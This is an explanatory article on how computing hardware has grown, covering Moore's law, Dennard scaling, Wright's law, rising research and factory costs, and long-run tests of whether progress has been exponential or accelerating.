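# Forms of growth in computing hardware and what they imply for forecasting progress

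## What is the difference between a doubling pattern, a compounding trend and a true exponential?

Since the 1970s, most computing hardware has relied on integrated circuits, or chips. A chip is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors, the electrical switches that process and store data. The best-known description of hardware progress is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, first described a similar pattern in 1965. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) describes it as an observed long-run trend, not a law of nature, and says it has lasted more than half a century.

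Some people describe progress in computing hardware as a regular doubling, some as a percentage gain that compounds each year, and some as exponential growth. All three descriptions can fit the same curve, but people often use them to mean different things. A doubling may mean that improvement comes in jumps, a compounding gain that it averaged a certain rate over some past period, and exponential growth that the rate is constant and will remain so. Anyone who projects how much computing power a given budget will buy in 2040 has to know which of these is true. Moore himself noted in *Lithography and the future of Moore's law* (1995) that "Moore's law" had come to refer to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks roughly straight on semi-log paper.

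### Three notations for one curve

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase stays proportional to its size. Its size after t years is y = y0·e^(kt), where y0 is the starting value, e is about 2.718 and k is the continuous growth rate, which does not change.

The other two notations, annual growth rate and doubling time, follow from k. Over one year the quantity multiplies by e^k, so the annual growth rate is e^k − 1. The doubling time T satisfies e^(kT) = 2, so kT = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and T ≈ 0.693/k. For a doubling time of two years, k is 0.347 and the annual growth rate is 41.4%. The growth rate is higher than 34.7% because what the quantity gains early in the year itself grows during the rest of it. Splitting the 100% gain evenly into 50% a year would overstate the rate, because two years of 50% growth multiply the quantity by 2.25.

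| Doubling time | k (per year) | Annual growth rate | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.693 | 100% | 1,024-fold | about 1,050,000-fold |
| 1.5 years | 0.462 | 58.7% | about 100-fold | about 10,300-fold |
| 2 years | 0.347 | 41.4% | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 3 years | 0.231 | 26.0% | about 10-fold | about 100-fold |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, lets readers switch between equivalent notations for growth. It shows the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys as growing 1.49-fold a year, doubling every 1.7 years, or growing by 0.17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

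The same trend has a different annual percentage when it is stated as a falling cost instead of a rising quantity. If the cost per transistor halves every two years, it falls by 29.3% a year, while the number of transistors per dollar rises by 41.4% a year.

The table also shows how far similar growth rates diverge over time. Doubling every 24 months means ten doublings in 20 years, or 1,024-fold growth. Doubling every 18 months means 13.3 doublings, or about 10,000-fold growth. Even rounding the annual rate from 41.4% to 40% reduces growth over 30 years from about 33,000-fold to about 24,000-fold.

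Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, applied the same test to real chips. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors. Doubling every two years from there gives about 52 million in 2000, roughly a quarter more than the 42 million on that year's Pentium 4. Doubling every 18 months, the rate many writers attribute to Moore, gives about 1.5 billion.

### Why a logarithmic scale gives a straight line

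Taking the natural logarithm of the exponential formula gives ln y = ln y0 + kt, the equation of a straight line with slope k. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. Equal distances on that axis represent equal ratios, so a rise from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 takes up as much height as a rise from one billion to two billion, and a quantity with a constant doubling time rises by the same distance in every period. The line bends upwards if the doubling time shrinks (superexponential growth) and flattens if growth approaches a limit, as on an S-shaped logistic curve.

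This makes a logarithmic chart the natural place to look for a change in the growth rate, but it also makes large deviations look small. On a chart that spans seven orders of magnitude, a chip with half the expected number of transistors sits below the line by about 4% of the chart's height, which few readers would notice.

Dates are another possible source of error. Tuomi points out that most charts of Moore's law do not specify how the chips were dated. The 16-kilobit memory chip belongs to 1976 if dated by availability, and perhaps to 1983 if dated by volume shipped. Seven years is three and a half doublings at a two-year pace, so the choice of date changes the expected value about 11-fold. Choosing whichever date fits the trend better for each chip can make irregular growth look like a steady exponential.

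### Steps, averages and constant rates

A doubling pattern, taken literally, means that growth comes in steps, with each product generation bringing a doubling and little happening in between. The clearest example comes from manufacturing. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), part of the semiconductor industry's joint planning document, defined a technology node, or generation of the manufacturing process, as a reduction in dimensions to about 0.7 times their previous size. *The Node Is Nonsense*, an article on how these generations got their names, explains why 0.7 was chosen. Shrinking both sides of a rectangle by 30% leaves 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its area, so about twice as many transistors fit into the same space.

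This definition doesn't specify how long a generation lasts. Density doubles with each generation whether manufacturers introduce a node every two years or every three, but it grows by 41% a year in the first case and 26% in the second. A new generation that brought much less than a doubling would refute the pattern, as would a record in which gains accumulate smoothly, without jumps.

A smooth curve is also wrong much of the time when growth comes in steps. *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, an essay from the late 1990s, describes the same growth in memory chips as a doubling every year and a half, 60% a year (58.7% before rounding), and a factor of 100 each decade. But capacity rose in fourfold jumps, from 1K bits in 1972 to 4K in 1975 and 16K in 1978. An exponential curve through those points gives about 10K for 1977, when the newest chip in the series still held 4K.

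A compounding trend is a more modest claim. It is the average growth rate over a stated past period, with any amount of noise around that average. For example, to measure the trend in *chip performance per dollar*, Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the inflation-adjusted dollars that buyers spent on them, then fitted an exponential trend to the twelve results. The average growth rate was 49% a year.

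Growth was seldom near 49%, however. It was 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The estimate also depends on the method, since the fit uses all twelve quarters, while the first and last quarters alone imply growth of about 40% a year. Because the record is so short and uneven, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is wide, running from 36% to 66%. Over ten years, growth at those two rates would be 22-fold and almost 160-fold.

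The 49% figure is an average for 2023 to 2025, so only better evidence about those years could refute it, such as corrected sales numbers or prices, many of which Epoch AI had to estimate. A flat year in 2027 would not change it. But an average growth rate can be calculated for any growing quantity, whatever the shape of its growth, which limits its use in forecasting. Something that rises in equal amounts from 1 to 11 over ten years grows by an average of 27% a year, but by 100% in the first year and 10% in the last. If it kept rising by the same amount, projecting the 27% forward would greatly overestimate its growth.

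A true exponential requires k itself to be constant, in the past and the future. It is the only one of these claims that yields a forecast without further assumptions, and it is the easiest to refute. If separate stretches of the record have slopes on a logarithmic scale that differ persistently, and by more than noise can explain, no single k describes them. The test needs data from several product generations, because hardware improves in steps and a single year can be flat even when the long-run slope never changes.

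Some computing records are far from the constant growth rate of a true exponential. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for computing, estimates that performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. If those estimates are even roughly right, the growth rate was not constant over the century.

Growth in Intel's microprocessors is harder to classify. Tuomi found that their transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. He concluded that Moore's law had never been valid. Our World in Data looks at a longer record on a logarithmic axis and concludes that growth has been exponential.

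Much of this disagreement comes from testing two different claims. Tuomi's own figures imply an average doubling time of 24.5 months from the 1971 chip to the Pentium 4, which fits a compounding trend well, but the rate was not constant, at least over stretches of five or ten years. Part of the variation reflects what Intel put on the chip rather than how well it could make transistors. For example, a version of its Celeron processor released in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, while a second version released a couple of months later had 19 million because Intel had moved fast memory onto the same piece of silicon.

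### What the growth figures measure

The Celeron example shows why a growth rate means little unless the quantity is named. Tuomi traces how "Moore's law" first referred to the number of components on a chip, then came to refer to processing power, the power of whole computers, and finally the price of computing, all of which can change at different rates.

The number of transistors on a chip equals the transistor density, measured in transistors per square millimetre, multiplied by the chip's area. Writers often confuse count with density; Our World in Data, for example, introduces its chart of counts as a chart of density. *Moore's Law, past and future*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, estimates density from a transistor's smallest footprint, which is the spacing between neighbouring wires multiplied by the spacing between neighbouring gates, the parts that switch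 transistors on and off. By that measure, density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002.

A designer can raise a processor's transistor count without packing transistors much more densely. NVIDIA says its Blackwell Ultra processor has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as its earlier Hopper. But Blackwell joins two dies, or separate pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reports that each die has 104 billion transistors and describes the manufacturing process as a refinement of the one used for Hopper. The count per die rose by only about 30%.

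Cost per transistor is the manufacturing cost of a square millimetre divided by the number of transistors on it. Chris Mack's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) reported that over the preceding decade the cost per unit of area had risen by about 10% a year, while the area per transistor had shrunk by about 25% a year. Multiplying 1.10 by 0.75 gives 0.825, so each transistor became 17.5% cheaper every year. At these rates, density doubles in 2.4 years, but cost per transistor takes 3.6 years to halve. If the cost of area rose fast enough, transistors would stop getting cheaper even if density kept growing at the same rate.

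Because these measures are multiplied and divided by one another, their continuous growth rates (k) add and subtract. In an example from the glossary of ITRS (2003), the number of functions on a chip (its bits or transistors) doubles every 1.5 years, so its k is 0.462. The cost of the chip doubles every six years, so its k is 0.116. The difference, 0.347, is the continuous rate at which the cost per function falls, and it corresponds to the industry's historical target of a 29% reduction a year.

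The number of operations a chip can perform per second depends on how many transistors it has, how fast they switch and how designers arrange them. Tuomi notes that Intel's 8088 processor needed an average of 12 clock cycles per instruction, while the processors of 2002 could complete three or more instructions in a single cycle. According to Moore, the 18-month figure came from an Intel colleague who combined the two-year doubling of transistors with rising clock speeds. If performance is proportional to both transistor count and clock speed, doubling it every 18 months requires clock speeds to rise by about 12% a year.

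Energy efficiency is the number of operations performed per joule. For decades it improved along with transistor density because of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors run faster at constant power per unit of area. The rule failed around 2005. Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum that very small transistors had begun to leak current even when they were off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage sharply. Manufacturers kept fitting more transistors into each square millimetre, but shrinking a transistor no longer made it both faster and more efficient.

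Price-performance, the peak number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, depends on more factors than the other measures. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that specialised features, such as support for less precise numbers, raised it up to tenfold beyond the underlying trend. Epoch AI removes much of that effect by multiplying each chip's operations by the number of bits in each operand, so halving the precision to double the speed doesn't count as an improvement.

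A chip's price also includes the seller's profit. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including a high margin, but values Google's in-house chips at what Google pays to procure them. In its data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because of this difference in margins. If Nvidia cut its prices, price-performance would rise without any change to the chips.

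## Why did chips improve at a steady rate for so long?

The idea that chips would improve at a steady rate began as an extrapolation from five devices. Nothing in the definition of transistor count, density or cost requires it. Later explanations of why the trend lasted draw on the physics of small transistors, learning in factories and competition between firms. The industry also had to keep spending more to sustain the trend.

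### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, head of research at the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) forecast how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a chip should have to minimize the cost of each component.

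Adding components to a chip at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of one piece of silicon and one package. But more complex chips are also more likely to contain a flaw, and beyond a certain point the cost of discarding faulty chips outweighs the saving. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. More complex chips could be built, but Moore was forecasting this most economical number. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975.

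Moore's chart showed component counts but didn't name the devices. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* describes how David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, identified them from an old photograph and a torn sheet of memo paper.

| Approximate year | Fairchild device | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register | about 18 |
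| 1964 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 |

Going from 1 to 58 takes 5.9 doublings, or almost exactly one a year. Ten more doublings from 64, the power of two nearest 58, give 65,536, which is the source of Moore's 65,000. However, the last three increases in the table get smaller, from 2.6-fold to 1.9-fold to 1.7-fold. Projecting the 1.7-fold increase forward would have given only about 12,000 components in 1975. Five devices are too few to settle which projection was better, especially since the decade counter may date from late 1964.

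Moore had reason to think there was room for growth. Manufacturing was already precise enough to fit a quarter of a million components on a square inch of silicon, so 65,000 would fit on a quarter of a square inch. He thought engineering effort would be enough to make such chips without too many defects. He later called the forecast a lucky guess, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, a history of the law that draws on his recollections.

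Ten years later, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32. Together they explain a 640-fold increase, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore attributed this to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's area on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components.

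Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer at the same rates, but he thought cleverness was nearly exhausted. A new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, already packed its components almost as tightly as possible, and he allowed for at most another factor of four from cleverness. Larger chips and finer lines alone provide 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. He forecast that by the end of the decade the number of components on a chip might double about every two years.

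Moore's new rate proved about right, but the slowdown came sooner than he expected. Charge-coupled memories failed commercially because natural background radiation corrupted their data, so the last gains from clever design never came. By the late 1970s the number of components per chip was doubling about every two years, from a lower level than he had projected.

Early progress also looks smoother in the record than it was. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he plotted only products close to the limit of what was possible, and he found none in those years. Designers had not yet worked out how to use all the components that factories could provide, so a chart of every chip on sale would have shown a dip.

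The popular figure of 18 months came from Moore's Intel colleague David House. "I never said 18 months", Moore insisted, as quoted in The Chip Letter. House combined the two-year doubling with rising speed, so his figure depended on smaller transistors continuing to get faster, which neither of Moore's forecasts required.

### Dennard scaling

Moore noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out how to shrink a transistor to get this result. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) sets out the steps for one generation, in which every length shrinks to 0.7 times its previous value.

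| Quantity | Reason for the change | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | Length times width, 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Voltage | Falls with length, to keep the electric field constant | 0.7 |
| Switching delay | Charges have a shorter distance to travel | 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | The inverse of the delay, 1/0.7 | 1.43 |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | Area divided by insulator thickness, 0.49/0.7 | 0.7 |
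| Power per transistor | Capacitance × voltage² × frequency, 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | Power per transistor divided by its area, 0.49/0.49 | 1 |

Twice as many transistors fit on the chip and each switches 43% more often, so the chip performs about 2.9 times as many switching operations per second without using more power or giving off more heat.

Progress compounded partly because each generation of chips ran no hotter than the last, so engineers could apply the same factor of 0.7 again and get the same proportional gain. But neither the rule nor the industry's definition of a node specifies how long a generation lasts.

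The industry never followed Dennard scaling exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) showed that the supply voltage of microprocessors stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while the smallest features shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. Manufacturers could do this because they had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that used roughly a tenth of the power. Voltage then began to fall in step with feature size, but designers were raising clock frequency about twofold per generation, well above the 1.43-fold that the rule allows. Power per unit of area rose about 30-fold as a result. Transistor counts kept growing throughout, so strict Dennard scaling can't have been necessary for Moore's law, at least while chips could still tolerate more heat.

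The rule failed because the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on, could not keep shrinking. As the gate voltage drops below the threshold, the current falls exponentially but never reaches zero, so some always leaks through. How quickly it falls depends on temperature, which does not shrink with the transistor. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, leakage changes 100-fold when the threshold moves by about 160 millivolts, or tenfold for every 80. Shrinking a 300-millivolt threshold to 0.7 times its value lowers it by 90 millivolts and multiplies the leakage by about 13. Chips might tolerate that increase for one generation, but not for several in a row.

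Once the threshold voltage stopped falling, lowering the supply voltage made transistors slower, so the supply voltage largely stopped falling too. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 1 volt. It also identifies a second obstacle, which is that the insulating layer under the gate had to get thinner with each generation and leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

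If the voltage in the table's calculation is held constant, each transistor uses as much power as before but occupies half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. Even if the clock frequency stays the same, heat per unit of area rises by 43%. Designers responded by holding clock frequencies down and spreading work over several processor cores on one chip.

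Writers date the end of Dennard scaling differently because they look at different symptoms. *Field-Effect Transistors based on 2-D Materials* (2023) places it in 2003, when supply voltage could no longer fall as fast as transistor dimensions. Shape of Code places it in 2007, when processor clock frequencies stopped rising. By either date, the second of the two factors behind House's 18-month figure was gone. Density kept growing, but later data are needed to tell whether it grew more slowly.

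### Wright's law and Sahal's result

Dennard's rule describes what a smaller transistor can do, but not why making one should keep getting cheaper. One answer is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative production (the total number made so far) doubles. The law generalises a pattern that Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported in 1936: the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled.

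The unit cost is c = a·x^(−b), where x is cumulative production, a is a constant and b measures how fast costs fall with experience. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so Wright's 20% drop corresponds to b = 0.32. Chipmaking offers many opportunities to learn this way, since engineers who process more silicon get more chances to find out what causes defects. Part of the effect may be economies of scale instead, because a firm that makes more chips each year spreads its fixed costs over more of them.

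Wright's law does not mention time. In 1979 Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, showed how it can nevertheless produce exponential progress. Suppose yearly production grows exponentially and equals q·e^(gt) after t years. Adding up all past production gives

x = (q/g)·e^(gt),

so cumulative production grows at the same continuous rate, g. Putting this into Wright's formula gives

c = a·(q/g)^(−b)·e^(−bgt).

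Only the last factor changes over time, so the cost falls exponentially at the continuous rate b × g. For example, if production doubles every year (g = 0.693) and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 29% (b = 0.5), the cost falls at a continuous rate of 0.347 and halves every two years.

Wright's law predicts that costs will fall exponentially over time if production grows exponentially. This makes the explanation hard to check, because the logarithm of cost then falls in a straight line against both the date and the logarithm of cumulative production. Forecasting tests therefore need industries or periods in which production grew less steadily.

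The direction of cause is also uncertain, because falling prices may have led to higher sales as well as resulted from them. The Chip Letter describes a cycle in which better chips enlarge the market, and revenue from the larger market funds the research and factories that produce better chips. This cycle could keep both growth rates roughly constant, but only while each improvement leads buyers to spend more in total.

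### A pace that firms expected of one another

None of this explains why the pace settled near two years rather than three or one and a half. Part of the answer may be that firms treated the pace as a schedule. A chipmaker planning a new generation depends on suppliers to have new machines ready and on customers to design products around chips that do not yet exist. If they all expect the next generation in about two years, each has a reason to be ready then, which helps make the forecast come true.

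Competition in memory chips shows how such expectations could constrain individual firms. In the late 1970s, American and Japanese companies were developing a new generation of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Each chip would hold 64K bits, four times as many as the previous generation. The American firms tried new techniques that would also serve for the 256K generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms mostly upgraded their 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier.

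In earlier years, delays at a few leading companies could have postponed a whole generation of chips, because nobody else could have supplied the market. This time, the late firms lost out to competitors. They were late because they had tried to advance faster than the usual pace, which proved as dangerous as falling behind it. Production costs fell quickly with volume, so whoever started first could cut prices just as the others were starting up. By 1983, Japanese companies held three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

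Memory chips improved at a fairly regular pace in the years that followed. Across 43 DRAM chips introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, density doubled about every 26 months, although the trend did not account for a quarter of the variation.

A shared target can't explain the whole record, however, because the trend began before the industry had one. Moore himself doubted that anyone planned a business around his 1975 forecast. The industry came to identify its own pace with Moore's law only around the mid-1980s, when the trend was already more than 20 years old, and joint roadmaps turned the law into a written plan in the 1990s. The law was also loosely defined. Moore had said only that the doubling time might approximate two years, so people could later count a pace of 26 months as confirming it. A shared schedule can keep firms at a similar pace and discourage them from slowing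 down, but they still have to invent the techniques needed to meet it.

### The cost of keeping the pace

Even if chips improved at a steady rate, the effort behind them grew. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an investor who helped fund Intel, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which is growth of 19% a year, or about 1,000-fold in 40 years. Individual machines have also become more expensive. According to The Chip Letter, the Dutch manufacturer ASML shipped Intel the first of a new generation of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, at a reported price of $275 million.

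Transistors can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. If the cost of a new factory doubles every four years, the area of silicon it processes stays the same, and the number of transistors per square millimetre doubles every two years, then the factory cost per transistor halves every four years. But the firm needs far more revenue to pay for each new factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for many of the largest designers, has been able to keep investing because its sales have grown strongly for two decades.

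Research effort has grown too. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They divided semiconductor firms' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, and compared that number with the growth rate of chip density, which had stayed at about 35% a year. They concluded that research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, had fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of almost 7% a year.

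The estimate assumes that chip density kept growing at the constant rate of Moore's law, so if progress slowed in the later years, research productivity fell even further. It also counts research on things other than density, such as chip design, and if the share of that work has grown, the true decline is smaller. Neither choice is likely to cancel out an 18-fold increase in research effort. Chips improved at a steady exponential rate at least partly because a rising number of people worked on progressively harder problems.

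### If investment stops growing

Dennard's rule doesn't predict how quickly new generations of chips would arrive if the industry kept spending at its current level but stopped increasing its budgets each year. The rule only covered how much each shrink improved speed and power. Since it failed, a delayed generation no longer brings the old gains when it arrives.

Wright's law predicts a marked slowdown if flat investment also means flat production. In the example above, production doubled every year and the cost halved every two years. Once production levels off, cumulative output rises by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The next halving of cost would take a little over four years and the one after that about 17. Costs would keep falling toward zero, but no longer exponentially.

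The estimate by Bloom and his co-authors implies a gentler slowdown. They estimate that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. That period had room for about 21 two-year doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the last. If the number of researchers stayed constant and that pattern continued, each doubling would take 14% longer than the one before. After five more doublings, or about 13 years, the doubling time would have grown from two years to almost four.

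Rising factory costs could lengthen the time between chip generations. Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, so with a new generation every two years, each factory costs 41% more than the last. If that increase comes with each generation rather than with time, a firm with a fixed yearly budget could afford the next factory after two years, another 2.8 years later and a third four years after that.

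A shared target could hide this pressure for a while, because firms that fear losing customers will cut other spending before they miss a generation. It could also make the eventual slowdown more sudden. If a leading manufacturer delayed a generation without losing customers to rivals, other firms would have little reason to keep spending to meet the old schedule, and suppliers would plan their next machines around the new schedule.

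## Is the long-run record a true exponential?

Integrated circuits date only from about 1960. Before them, people calculated with machines built from separate transistors, vacuum tubes, relays or gears, and until about 1900 mostly by hand. A record that includes all of these is long enough to test whether the growth rate stayed constant. Researchers who tested this found that it did not, but they disagree about which curve should replace the exponential.

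### Six records of progress since the nineteenth century

In 2006 Koh and Magee published long data series on storing, transmitting and processing information. For each task they measured raw performance and performance per inflation-adjusted dollar, regardless of the technology used.

| Task | Performance | Performance per dollar | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Megabits per cubic centimetre | Megabits per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic and optical disks |
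| Transmission | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Computation | Millions of instructions per second (MIPS) | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

Koh and Magee fitted straight lines to the logarithms of these series and concluded that all six were roughly exponential. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested that conclusion on the same data. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

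Both teams used only record-setting data points, meaning machines that beat every earlier one. They therefore needed to find only the best machines of each period, not survey all old equipment. But a stall produces no new records and therefore no data points, so the series would look the same whether progress continued or stopped just after the last record.

Nagy and colleagues found that the straight-line fits broke two assumptions of ordinary regression. The points did not scatter evenly around the line, and neighbouring points tended to miss it in the same direction. A single persistent disturbance can keep a long run of points above or below the line, which can look like a bend. To account for this, they let the errors of two points d years apart have a correlation of e^(−d/ρ). If ρ were 10 years, the correlation would be 0.61 for points five years apart and 0.14 for points 20 years apart.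 Allowing for this correlation makes a false bend less likely to pass the test.

They then fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here α and β set the level and pace of growth, and λ sets the shape of the curve. When λ is 1, the formula gives a straight line on an ordinary chart. As λ approaches 0, it becomes e^(α + βt), a true exponential. When λ is below 0, growth is superexponential. The doubling time implied by the current growth rate changes by 0.693 × λ years every year, so it stays constant only if λ is 0.

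In all six series, the 95% confidence interval for λ was entirely below zero. Doubling times had been getting shorter, so a constant growth rate did not fit.

However, the six results amount to closer to three independent confirmations, because performance and performance per dollar come largely from the same machines. All three records also move from mechanical or early electrical devices to electronic ones, and the slow early growth accounts for much of the curves' bend.

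Nagy and colleagues also sketched a theory of why such curves might arise. Suppose an innovation requires many fairly independent steps and arrives when engineers complete the last one. The arrival date then usually follows one of three types of probability distribution. Under some further assumptions about cost, these lead to growth that is slower than exponential, exactly exponential or faster than exponential. Exponential growth is the borderline case, so the theory gives no particular reason to expect it.

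### Why the fitted curve reaches infinity

When λ is negative, the doubling time falls linearly and reaches zero at the date −(α + 1/λ)/β. At that date, the formula divides by zero and performance becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Suppose λ is −0.1 and the doubling time is now three years. The doubling time then shrinks by 0.069 years each year and reaches zero in about 43 years, after infinitely many doublings. The first ten doublings take half of that time, about 22 years. The next ten take half of what is left, about 11 years, and the ten after that take a little over five.

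Nagy and colleagues did not treat the date of the singularity as a forecast, because no machine can have infinite performance. They argued that if the curve describes the past correctly, it must break down before the singularity. Their estimated dates were also too uncertain to be useful.

Predicted singularity dates depend heavily on where the data end. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), which covers similar fits to evolution and human history, repeats a comparison from earlier work. Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon would have predicted one only 30 years ahead, but both dates passed long ago.

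### Rival curves

Nagy and colleagues compared their curve with two others that can also bend upwards on a logarithmic chart. A two-piece exponential grows at one constant rate up to a certain year and at another afterwards. A double exponential, which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed in 2001, has a continuous growth rate that itself grows exponentially. Its doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so it has no singularity.

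Anyone who picks the breakpoint by eye can choose one that suits a preferred story. Nagy and colleagues therefore let the fitting procedure choose the year. They ranked the curves by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a close fit and penalises each extra parameter by the logarithm of the number of data points. With 30 points, for instance, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 3.4, which the improvement in fit must outweigh. The plain exponential has four parameters (counting two for the errors), the two-piece version has six and the others have five, so the penalty differs between them.

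The two-piece exponential scored better than the power function on every series except transmission speed, while the double exponential scored worse than the power function on four of the six. These differences were too small to rank the three curves. Only the plain exponential clearly failed, since a separate test also rejected it in favour of the two-piece exponential on every series.

The choice between these curves greatly affects forecasts. The table below compares three curves that start with the same three-year doubling time. The two accelerating curves also start with the same acceleration, with λ = −0.1 for the power function.

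| Form | Growth after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10-fold | 102-fold | about 10,000-fold |
| Double exponential | 13-fold | 355-fold | about 4 million-fold |
| Power function | 14-fold | 493-fold | about 160 billion-fold |

The two accelerating curves differ by only 3% after 10 years, much less than the usual scatter in hardware data, but by a factor of 40,000 after 40 years.

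A two-piece exponential whose break is in the past would follow the first row, because its second piece has a constant growth rate. This curve scored best, which supports an ordinary exponential forecast from the recent rate, while the curves that scored nearly as well imply acceleration. But Nagy and colleagues distrusted the two-piece curve as a predictor, because a trend that has changed once without explanation may change again.

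### A break around the Second World War

The economist William Nordhaus also found acceleration, but as a sudden break rather than the gradual change that a smooth curve shows. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he collected prices and performance for 253 devices and methods, from manual arithmetic to the computers of 2006. He set the speed of a person calculating by hand at 1. To measure speed, he relied mainly on the time an addition took for early machines and on benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs, for modern ones.

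Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of that fall came after the Second World War. A statistical test found that the trend most likely changed in 1944, although it could not clearly distinguish that year from nearby ones. Before the war, computing improved by around 3% a year, which Nordhaus thought was close to productivity growth in the whole economy.

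Mechanical aids had brought only modest gains. Nordhaus recounts a 1946 contest in Tokyo between a champion abacus user and the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan. The abacus user took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, and the calculator operator took 120.

The table shows the continuous rate at which the cost of computing fell from each period's median device to the next period's.

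| Periods compared | Continuous rate of decline in cost | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to late 19th century | 3.8% a year | 18 years |
| Late 19th century to 1900–39 | 1.1% | 63 years |
| 1900–39 to 1940s | 5.3% | 13 years |
| 1940s to 1950s | 38.9% | 1.8 years |
| 1950s to 1960s | 42.7% | 1.6 years |
| 1960s to 1970s | 31.1% | 2.2 years |
| 1970s to 1980s | 28.8% | 2.4 years |
| 1980s to 1990s | 74.2% | 0.9 years |
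| 1990s to 2000–06 | 60.6% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus warns of large errors in the data from before 1945. He considered only 12 of 32 early technologies reasonably well documented, and estimates of an early machine's performance could differ by a factor of three. A threefold error at one end of a 50-year period changes the annual rate by only about two percentage points, which could explain much of the variation before the war but not the jump from about 5% to almost 40%.

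The postwar figures don't fit a smoothly accelerating curve either. Halving times lengthened from the 1960s to the 1980s and then fell sharply. A change in the mix of machines may explain part of this pattern. The median computer of the 1980s had half as much fast memory as that of the 1970s, probably because small personal computers had entered the sample. But Nordhaus also fitted trends to the individual machines and again found slow progress in the 1970s and a significant acceleration from 1985. An earlier version of his work, summarised in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, found growth of under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year from 1980 to 2001.

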